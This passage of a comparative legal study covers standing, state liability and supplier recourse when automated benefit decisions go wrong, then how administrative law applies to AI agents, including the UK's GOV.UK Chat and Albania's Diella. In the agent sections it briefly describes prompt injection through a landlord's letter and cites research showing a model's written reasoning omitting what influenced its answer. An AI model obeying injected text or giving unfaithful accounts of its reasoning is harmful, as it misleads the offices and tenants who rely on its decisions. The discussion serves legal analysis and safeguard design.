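In the unemployment case, an association for unemployed people wants to join the lawsuit and see the source code. The experts expect it to succeed in Spain and the United States. In Italy it would have to show an interest separate from the individual claimant's. In the Netherlands it needs legal personality, a relevant purpose in its statutes and actual work in the field. Austria recognises such groups as "social watchdogs" with a right to request information, which is narrower than a right to challenge the decision.

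The answer is no in Britain, Germany and China. Germany lets associations sue mainly in special fields such as environmental law. In Estonia, the association could complain to the equality commissioner but not join the case. In France, anyone can request source code, and fifteen organisations were able to bring the case against the family-benefits score. De Bellis still counts France as a no because only the person concerned may demand an explanation of an individual decision, but that is too narrow a view of French law.

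Dutch administrative courts review decisions about individuals, and an authority's choice to use a program is not such a decision. An association that objects to the program itself therefore has to go to a civil court, where it can bring a collective action and ask the judges to declare it unlawful or prohibit its use. A collective action is the better route against a mistake built into the program, such as the one about back pay.

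### Who compensates for a wrongly stopped benefit

Suppose Berg had been receiving €300 a month when the program read her March wages and stopped the payments. Seven months later a court rules that back pay is not regular income. By then she has paid €240 in overdraft charges, lost her flat over unpaid rent and spent €1,500 on moving. In Germany, Spain and France, the office owes her the seven missing payments, €2,100. She was entitled to this money all along, so it is not compensation. The dispute is over whether the office must also compensate her for the €1,740 in charges and moving costs and for seven months of worry.

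Under German law, Section 839 of the Civil Code makes officials liable if they deliberately or negligently breach a duty owed to another person, and Article 34 of the constitution transfers that liability to the state. No official handled Berg's file, and a program cannot be negligent, so she has to look for negligence among the people who specified, approved, tested or monitored the program. She does not need to name anyone, because poor organisation can be enough. But she normally has to prove the fault, and the evidence is in the office's files.

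Her claim could fail even if she gets those files. If a lawyer at the office had carefully studied the back pay question and reached a defensible view, the office was not negligent just because the court later disagreed. If Berg proves negligence, she can recover the €1,740, but nothing for the worry. German law compensates personal suffering only for bodily harm or imprisonment, as Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer explain in their answer to the football fan's case. She also loses the claim if she carelessly failed to challenge the decision in time.

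The gap in German law is older than AI. In 1970 the Federal Court of Justice refused compensation for an accident caused by faulty traffic lights, for which no official was to blame. The State Liability Act of 1981 would have treated the failure of a technical device as a breach of duty if the device exercised public power in place of people. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the act down a year later because the federation had no power to pass it. The constitution has given the federation that power since 1994, but no new act has followed. In 1986 an injured driver won compensation for traffic lights that showed green in both directions. The claim succeeded under a statute of North Rhine-Westphalia that makes public order authorities liable without fault, but Berg's housing office is not such an authority.

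In Spain, Law 40/2015 requires public authorities to compensate people for injuries that result from the "normal or abnormal functioning of public services". Berg has to show her loss and trace it to the decision, but she doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. She can also claim compensation for distress.

Berg's claim could still fail. The authority does not pay for force majeure or for damage that the person has a legal duty to bear, and the annulment of a decision does not in itself create a right to compensation. Spanish courts have sometimes held that people must bear the loss if the authority applied the law reasonably but wrongly. That brings back part of the German question, and it could count against Berg because the meaning of "regular income" was open. The law also excludes damage that nobody could have foreseen or prevented given the state of science and technology. An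 office could not plausibly invoke this exclusion for a program that compares two numbers, but it might try to for a learning system.

French law may serve Berg best, even though it requires fault. Since the *Blanco* ruling of 1873, which della Cananea recalls, the liability of the French state has followed its own rules instead of the Civil Code. The fault can lie with the service as a whole, so a claimant doesn't have to identify an official at fault. In 1973 the Conseil d'État added that an unlawful decision is a fault even if the authority merely misjudged the case. So once the court has ruled that back pay does not count, Berg has established fault, however reasonable the office's view was. She still has to show a direct and certain loss, which can include distress.

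The French approach is less generous when only the procedure was wrong. If Berg really was over the limit and the office merely forgot to mention the algorithm, a lawful decision would have cost her just as much, so she would get no compensation. (Some French benefit disputes also go to the ordinary courts, which apply the Civil Code.)

In all three countries the moving costs are the hardest part to recover. The office can argue that the landlord ended the tenancy, or that the claimant could have asked a court for interim payments. The overdraft charges are easier to recover because they follow more directly from the missing money.

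Dutch law is close to French law here. Once a court has annulled a decision, Dutch judges assume that the decision was unlawful and that the authority is responsible. The administrative court can award up to €25,000, and larger claims go to the civil courts. In Italy, Berg would have to prove that the administration as a whole was negligent, for instance by making a significant programming error or seriously neglecting its checks. She might prove this more easily if many tenants had complained about the same mistake.

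On the hooligan case, Zußner argues that under Austrian law the program's warning is not itself the cause of the discrimination if an official issues the ban. This does not excuse the official, who may have been careless in relying on the warning. But the official's signature then lets the authority present the program's error as mere background, which does not help the person affected.

Article 82 of the GDPR provides a separate claim throughout the EU. A controller must pay for damage caused by a breach of the regulation, including distress, unless it proves that it was not responsible. Many German claims fail because the claimant bears that burden of proof. Berg would still have to show that the breach caused her loss. If no law authorised the office to automate the decision, she could argue that an official would have noticed the back pay. She would have no claim under Article 82 if the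 office automated lawfully and its only error was misreading the housing statute.

### Recourse against the software supplier

An authority that has compensated Berg may be able to recover the money from the company that built the program, depending mainly on their contract. Ferrari Zumbini reports that Dutch authorities use standard clauses that require suppliers to provide transparency and documentation and to allow for human intervention, while the authority keeps the final responsibility. Such clauses help the authority explain its decisions but do not necessarily help it recover its losses.

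If the office told the supplier to compare the monthly figure with the limit, the supplier delivered what it had promised, so the office has no claim. This is probably the typical case, since the mistake was a legal one. If the specification excluded back pay and a programmer overlooked the instruction, the supplier broke the contract. Even then, many software contracts cap the supplier's liability, and the losses from an error repeated in thousands of cases can easily exceed the cap. The supplier can also point out that the office tested and accepted the program.

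Berg has no contract with the supplier, and general tort law often does not cover a purely financial loss caused by negligence. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive to make claims over AI easier. It would have allowed courts to order companies and other users to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, to presume a causal link between the defendant's fault and what the system did. The proposal still generally required fault, so it would have eased the German problem of proof without removing it. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect the member states and Parliament to agree.

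The new Product Liability Directive remains in place, and member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. According to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), it expressly covers software and AI systems and drops the old €500 threshold for damages. A manufacturer is liable for a defective product even without fault. In technically complex cases, courts can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage.

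The directive will nevertheless be of little use to most people harmed by administrative decisions. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses such as a missing benefit, an overdraft charge or the cost of a removal van. It does cover medically recognised harm to mental health, so a tenant who became seriously depressed after losing her flat could in principle sue the manufacturer. She would have to show that the program was defective, which is difficult if it did what the office had ordered. The new rules apply only to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, so the old law still governs older programs.

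### The rules side by side

The table describes the law as of December 2026. In every country listed except Australia, Article 22 of the GDPR applies in addition to the national rules on human involvement.

| Country | Whose act it is | Human involvement required | Route of challenge | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | The authority's | None for bound decisions if a law permits automation; normally an official where there is discretion | Objection where available, then court | The state, if someone was at fault |
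| Spain | That of the body named in advance | None under the general law; some regions require a person for certain decisions | Administrative appeal, then court | The authority, without proof of fault |
| France | The authority's | None at first, unless the decision uses sensitive data; a person must take part in deciding an appeal | Administrative appeal, then court | The authority; an unlawful decision counts as fault |
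| Italy | That of the authority holding the power | A person who can check and overrule the result; AI may only support | Administrative court | The authority, if negligent as an organisation |
| Austria | That of the competent authority | Approval by an authorised person, unless a statute waives it | Complaint to an administrative or tax court | The public body, if someone was at fault, for financial loss |
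| Finland | The authority's | Named people approve the rules beforehand; an official assesses anything that needs judgement | Free review by a person, then court | The public body or the official, as the law provides |
| Netherlands | The authority's | Profiling without an official needs a specific legal basis | Objection, then administrative court; civil court for the system itself | The authority, once a court has annulled the decision |
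| Australia | The agency's, if a statute says so; otherwise uncertain | None if a statute authorises the program | Internal review, tribunal or court | No general right to damages; Robodebt victims relied on settlements |

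## Applying these rules to AI agents

Each program in the national cases so far did one job, such as calculating a debt, scoring a household or assigning a teacher to a school. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions and tools. An agent checking the month's housing allowances for an office might search a register, read a letter, change a payment and write to the tenant, in a sequence nobody set in advance. The British and Albanian governments have announced such agents, but what they have launched so far mostly answers questions.

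### What the United Kingdom has launched and what it plans

GOV.UK Chat went live in the British government's app in May 2026 (Government Digital Service, *GOV.UK Chat launches*, 2026). People can ask it a question instead of searching 80,000 pages of guidance. In two earlier pilots, more than 10,000 users asked 26,000 questions on subjects such as tax, benefits and visas (Government Digital Service, *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026). Its answers are not administrative decisions, but a wrong answer can still do harm, because someone who reads that they do not qualify for a benefit may never apply, leaving no decision to challenge.

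Agents that complete tasks are still at the planning and trial stage. The UK Government's *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home* describes an agent that could update the address on a digital driving licence, register someone with a new doctor and put them on the right electoral roll. Trials could start with employment and skills, and a national rollout could follow from late 2027. AI News' *Anthropic selected to build government AI assistant pilot* (2026) reported that the government chose the AI company Anthropic in January 2026 to build an assistant. The assistant is meant for jobseekers first. FutureScot's *Anthropic to build and pilot a dedicated AI assistant tool* adds that its use will be optional and that the pilot was due later in 2026. It is unclear whether the pilot has started.

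The government is also experimenting with ways to pass GOV.UK Chat users to a department's own AI agent, according to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025). None of these announcements gives an agent the power to refuse, stop or reclaim a benefit.

### Albania's virtual minister

Albania appears to have gone much further. On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an avatar from the government's online services portal, as minister for artificial intelligence in charge of public procurement. He promised "100% incorruptible" tenders.

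Legally, Diella is not a minister. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains that Article 100 of the constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person. It also reports that the decree on the new cabinet did not list Diella but made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister. A month after the announcement, DW found no evidence that Diella decided anything. Diella was still answering simple questions on the portal.

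The decree settles little beyond who answers to parliament for the system. In that respect it resembles the director-general clause that Finland's Constitutional Law Committee criticised. A company that loses a tender needs to know who rejected its bid and why, and Rama's general responsibility does not help it find out. In a speech published by the Albanian Government, Rama said that the competent commission would keep the final decision and that every step Diella took would be auditable. If so, a losing company could challenge an ordinary human decision.

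However, the commission would base its decision on "all the information provided by Diella". EUISS (2025), the European Union's institute for security studies, warned that Diella would make countless "micro-decisions" when sorting, ranking and framing that information. If Diella ranks one bid first and reduces the others to a paragraph each, the commission has a real choice only if its members read the bids themselves.

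DW also reported that EU law, which Albania hopes to adopt, requires a human decision-maker to sign off on every algorithm that influences public administration. This overstates what the AI Act requires. The Act does not list public procurement as a high-risk use and rarely requires a person to approve individual decisions.

Since then Diella has been in the news mainly because of two legal disputes. In one, the actor Anila Bisha, whose face and voice the avatar uses, says she agreed only to their use for a year in the portal's chatbot. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that she sued the Council of Ministers, the state IT agency AKSHI, a private company and Rama for €1 million. She could not have sued Diella because it is not a legal person. The government rejects her claims.

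The other dispute concerns AKSHI, which developed Diella. Prosecutors accuse its director and deputy director of rigging tenders for a criminal group. By August 2026 they had charged both but indicted neither, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. The allegations still matter, because a promise that every step will be auditable gives little assurance if the body that runs the system also controls the logs.

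Rama presented a new procurement model on 17 November 2026 (Vizion Plus, *Prezantohet modeli i ri i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, 2026). According to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, the government was only then ready to start building the electronic system for it. Diella is to pull a company's details from more than 40 public registers, and the government is preparing it to help with technical specifications, price limits and the evaluation of bids. Humans are still to make the decisions. According to the headline of 24 Orë's *Rama*, he also said that month that he aimed for a procurement process run entirely through AI. That aim is compatible with human decisions only if the commission's decision does not count as part of the process, or if the commission does very little.

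### What agents add

Administrative law applies to identifiable decisions, but an agent's result may depend on many small choices that don't look like decisions. Suppose an agent takes 40 steps in each case and gets each step right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets every step right in about 67% of cases (0.99⁴⁰) and makes at least one mistake in the other third. Fewer than a third of the results will be wrong, because many mistakes are harmless and an agent can correct some of its own. Still, a supplier that advertises 99% accuracy per step has said little about the accuracy of the final decisions.

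An AI agent, like a human official, makes many small choices in each case. A court can question an official about those choices, and it can read the fixed sequence of steps in an ordinary program. It can examine an agent's choices only if somebody has arranged for the agent to keep a full log.

Mistakes can do more direct harm when an agent has tools. A scoring model can only produce a number, whereas an agent with write access to the payment system can stop somebody's rent money. What an agent can do therefore depends at least as much on its access rights as on its instructions. Tools also expose it to text from outsiders. A landlord's letter could contain a line telling any AI that reads it to record the tenancy as ended. EUISS lists this kind of attack, called prompt injection, among the risks for Diella. Anna Berg's original program was immune to it because it read only numbers from a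 register.

An agent can also handle the same file differently each time it runs, because a language model usually selects its words partly at random, and a slightly different sentence early on can lead to a different next step. One run might produce a suspension and another a question to the tenant. This is a problem for equal treatment and also for proof, because a judge who runs the agent again may get a different result. The problem of proof is smaller, since courts cannot rerun an official either and rely on what the official wrote in the file at the time.

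Finally, the office may not control the model. Many authorities will rent one that runs on a supplier's servers. EUISS notes signs that Diella uses OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, although no official document confirms this. If the supplier replaces the model, the agent may start to treat fluctuating pay differently even though the office has changed nothing. Some agents also keep notes from earlier cases and consult them later, so their decisions can change even when the model stays the same. A note such as "back pay counts as income" would work like an internal guideline that no official adopted.

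### A benefits agent, step by step

Suppose Berg receives a housing allowance. One night an agent goes through the office's files, instructed to find allowances that may no longer be due and deal with them. In this version of the invented statute, the office "may" suspend payment while it investigates serious doubts.

The agent first gathers records and finds in the wage register that Berg's March pay was over the limit. This search needs a basis in data protection law, but it is not an administrative decision because it has no binding effect on Berg. (If the agent ordered her employer to hand over payroll records and the law obliged the employer to comply, that order would be a decision addressed to the employer.) As the data controller, the office is responsible for the search. Authorities can usually choose how thoroughly to investigate. If the agent stops at the register, it has made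 the choice that matters most to Berg, because her payslip would have revealed the back pay. A court would need a record of each query and its result, and of the documents the agent could have opened but did not.

Next, the agent opens a review. Most legal systems treat this as a preparatory step by the office, which Berg cannot challenge separately. It may still count as an automated decision under the reasoning in SCHUFA if a suspension nearly always follows. The office can choose whom to review, and Berg's file alone cannot show whether the agent chose fairly. The court would need the reason for selecting her and figures on tenants with similar wages whom the agent did not select.

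The suspension clearly has legal effect, and it involves discretion because the office must weigh its doubts against the harm to a tenant who needs the money for rent. The suspension is the office's act if a statute attributes it to the office or if, as Hans Peter Bull argued in Germany, the officials who handed over the procedure supplied the necessary will. Bull's argument is harder to apply here because those officials approved a goal and a set of tools, not a rule that leads to this result.

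When the agent changes a field in the payment system, the money stops, perhaps days before a letter arrives. A German administrative act takes effect only when the authority notifies the person, so until then the office is failing to pay an allowance it owes. A court would want to know exactly when the agent changed the field, under whose access rights, with which model version and instructions, and what it had weighed against the doubts.

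The agent then writes the notice, which gives the reasons and starts the period for objecting. Writing it involves no separate discretion, but the wording can change what the office has decided. If the notice says Berg's entitlement "has ended", it announces more than a suspension. German courts read an administrative act as a reasonable recipient would understand it, so they might treat the notice as ending the allowance. The majority in *Pintarich* would ask whether anyone had concluded that the allowance should end.

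The reasons are the other difficulty, because a language model can write a persuasive justification that had nothing to do with its earlier steps. The office therefore needs to be able to trace each reason in the notice to an entry that the agent logged when it acted. Even that may not be enough, because a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern. A log of searches and payments is therefore better evidence than a log of what the model wrote about its reasoning.

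### The five national tests

The German, Spanish, French, Italian and Finnish rules on automation do not mention AI agents, so how they apply to this one has to be inferred. In the table, no official takes part unless one is mentioned.

| Country | Gathering records and opening the review | Suspending payment | Writing the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | No answer in the rule on automated acts | Blocked, because the office has discretion | Permitted once an official has decided |
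| Spain | Permitted if the office names the bodies in charge | Permitted on the same condition, but some regions block it | Permitted on the same condition |
| France | No clear answer until the courts decide whether selection is a decision | Blocked unless the office controls the agent's criteria and can explain the result | Permitted, but it must mention the algorithm |
| Italy | Permitted as support for an official | Blocked | Permitted as a draft for the official |
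| Finland | No answer in the 2023 rules | Blocked, because no person wrote the decision rules | Permitted once an official has decided |

In Germany, § 31a of the Tenth Book of the Social Code would require an official to decide on the suspension because it involves discretion, at least on the finance committee's reading. If the statute obliged the office to suspend payment, the need for an official would depend on whether the term "regular income" is too vague for a machine to apply.

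German law requires an authority to consider facts that the automatic procedure would miss. With a rule-based program, this duty meant that Berg's remark about back pay went to an official. An AI agent can read the remark, so an office could argue that the automatic procedure no longer misses it and no official needs to see it. The wording of the duty allows this argument, but accepting it would remove much of the safeguard's practical value. A court could answer that an agent that reads a remark and misjudges it has not considered it properly, but the dispute would then be about the quality of the agent's work rather than whether a person must be involved.

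German unemployment insurance law lets the employment agency provisionally stop a payment, without a formal decision, when it learns of certain facts that end the claim. § 31a covers only administrative acts, so it does not address an AI agent that uses this power. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply, because losing the money significantly affects the person.

Spain's Article 41 is broad enough to cover the search of the register. Its weak point is the duty to name the body that defines the specifications, because the article does not set how detailed those specifications must be. That body may have given the agent only a goal, in which case the model determines how back pay is treated. As a practical remedy, an office can withhold the key to its electronic seal from the agent. The agent could then prepare a suspension, but an official would have to release it.

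France's Constitutional Council requires the controller to define the criteria in advance, so an agent that works out its own criteria from a general goal does not meet this condition. The French ban on self-revising algorithms would probably also cover an agent that relies on its own notes, or on a model that the supplier updates without the office's approval. The office can avoid the ban by fixing the model version and switching off the notes, but it must still explain in detail how the agent treated Berg.

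Article 47 of the French data protection act creates a less obvious obstacle by excluding sensitive data from automated decisions. An agent that is free to search the file may come across such data, for example in a doctor's letter, so a French office would have to restrict what the agent can read as well as what it can do.

In Italy, an official must decide on the suspension, because Article 14 of Law 132/2025 allows AI only to support decisions. Law 241/1990 also requires a named official for each procedure, so someone must be in charge of the review even if the agent opened it. Under the case law, the authority must also be able to disclose the priorities its algorithm applies, but an agent may have no fixed priorities.

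The Finnish rules block the agent's decision most clearly, but they regulate only the final decision. An office could therefore let the agent collect the facts, have an official assess the back pay, and leave the calculation and the letter to a rule-based program. It is less clear whether a provisional suspension counts as a final decision. Even if it does not, the office has no permission to automate it, because the Constitutional Law Committee expects automation to have a precise basis in statute.

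Adding an official at the suspension step would remove the main obstacle in all five countries, at least if the official meets the standard of Article 22. Meeting that standard takes more work with an agent than with a score, because the official has to open the payslip as well as the agent's summary, which may not mention it. The suspension could then reach grade 3 on the six-grade scale of human involvement, even though nobody had checked how the agent chose Berg for review.

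### Agency law as a model

Some scholars turn to the law of agency, the private law on people who act for others. Such an agent owes the principal loyalty and care and must stay within the authority the principal has given. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses this law and the economic theory behind it to describe what can go wrong with AI agents. An AI agent may have information its user lacks, it has discretion, and it may pass tasks to other agents. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of monitoring and incentives will work well on systems that act very quickly and make decisions people cannot interpret.

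Applying these rules to AI agents is an analogy, not a statement of current law. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of American case law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

The analogy also fails when an agent acts for the state. In private law, a company may be bound by what its agent appeared to have authority to do. The US Supreme Court refused to apply this rule to the government in *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947). A local official had told farmers that federal insurance covered their reseeded wheat, but the regulations excluded it. The farmers lost because officials get their powers from the law and cannot enlarge them by making promises. If the same held for AI agents, a tenant who relied on a mistaken promise from the office's agent would bear the loss. European legal systems often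 give more protection to people who rely on an authority's statements, so the result could differ there.

Agency law may still be useful as a checklist. A housing office could write its AI agent a mandate that lists the records it may open, the payments it may change and the cases it must refer, and that forbids it to delegate to other agents. Spain already mandates part of this by requiring authorities to name the bodies in charge.

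### A duty on agents to follow the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law, especially when governments use those agents. Under their proposal, the law would impose duties on the agents themselves without making them legal persons.

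The argument is that a government normally needs officials to carry out anything illegal, and some of them will refuse, delay or talk to a journalist. Agents loyal to whoever instructs them would remove this seldom-noticed safeguard. Robodebt gives the argument some support, because government lawyers objected, but it also shows how weak the safeguard can be, because other officials went ahead anyway.

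One objection is that the law is often unclear. If the agent refuses to suspend Berg's allowance on the ground that back pay is not regular income, it has decided a legal question that belongs to the office and then to the courts. German civil service law has a procedure that could limit this problem. An official who doubts that an order is lawful must raise the doubt with a superior, and then with the next superior. If both confirm the order, the official must normally carry it out, with exceptions for orders that are recognisably criminal or violate human dignity. An agent could follow the same procedure, and its objections would be on record if the case came to court.

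O'Keefe and his co-authors also limit the problem by concentrating on serious and fairly clear violations. Their proposal would therefore do less for ordinary benefit cases, where the mistake is usually a misread statute, not a crime. And if only the agent has a duty, Berg has no one to claim damages from, so state liability would still be necessary.

### Limits on delegating public power

A third group of papers concerns how much power a state may hand over at all. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) discusses Australia, where agents could act too fast and in too great numbers for any accountable official to review. In one example, an agent raises a debt or refuses a benefit on a basis the statute does not support, and nobody can show that an officer made the decision. The paper says there are legitimate doubts about whether the constitution permits such delegation without meaningful oversight,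 because the constitution assumes that responsibilities are given to humans.

*Pintarich* fits that view, since the majority held that a decision requires a mental process. But the majority was interpreting what counts as a decision, not setting a constitutional limit on delegation, and Australian statutes already let programs make binding decisions. The doubt about delegation is better founded for agents than for those programs, because a legislature can find out which rule a rule-based program will apply but leaves more of the rule open when it authorises an agent.

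American scholars have discussed a similar question for longer. *Regulating by Robot* (2017), by Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, argues that machine learning can fit within existing limits on delegation, largely because people still have to specify what the algorithm should achieve. This is a good answer for a model that predicts one quantity, but it is less complete for an agent. An instruction such as "deal with allowances that are no longer due" specifies an aim but not when the agent should ask the tenant before acting.

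*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) looks for lessons in how the US Congress controls expert agencies. Congress may delegate only within limits, and it often knows less about the subject than the agency does. If it interferes too much, it loses the benefit of the agency's expertise. Administrative law makes up for Congress's lack of knowledge with procedures, such as public consultation before an agency adopts a rule. The paper argues that public participation should be part of any delegation to AI as well.

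A critic could object that these procedures protect people by being slow, while an agent may process ten thousand files within hours, too many for a consultation on each. The office can instead apply the procedure to the agent's mandate, publishing its goal, tools and limits and inviting comments before the agent starts. Finland's deployment decision already assigns responsibility at that stage, though for programs whose rules people wrote. An agent's mandate would reveal less than such rules about how it will treat a particular tenant, so the office would also have to publish test results on typical cases, including some with back pay.

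### Agents that act for companies and citizens

Most of these rules bind only the state. A private landlord needs no statutory power to have an AI agent reject Berg as a tenant, and in general does not have to hear her or give reasons. The landlord may choose freely within the limits of discrimination and consumer law, so a ban on automated discretion would make little sense. The rejection also does not become final if she fails to challenge it within a month. Article 22 of the GDPR is an important exception because it also binds companies.

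Attributing an AI agent's actions is often simpler in the private sector. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay because the airline was responsible for everything on its website. The tribunal did not have to ask whether anyone had formed a will or whether the chatbot was competent to promise a discount. A public authority's promise may be invalid because the law did not allow it, whereas a company can be bound even by an unwise promise.

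Public law can apply to a private company that uses an agent to exercise powers the state has given it, because the company counts as an authority when it exercises those powers. The electricity companies in the BOSCO case are harder to classify, because they only passed on the program's result.

The agents that the British government plans raise the reverse problem, since the state would build them but they would act for the citizen. If Berg used one to report her income and it left out the explanation about back pay, the housing office could treat the report as her own statement, as it would if a friend had filled in the form. She could answer that the government supplied the agent. A statute could settle this in advance by making the authority that provides the agent bear the consequences of its mistakes.
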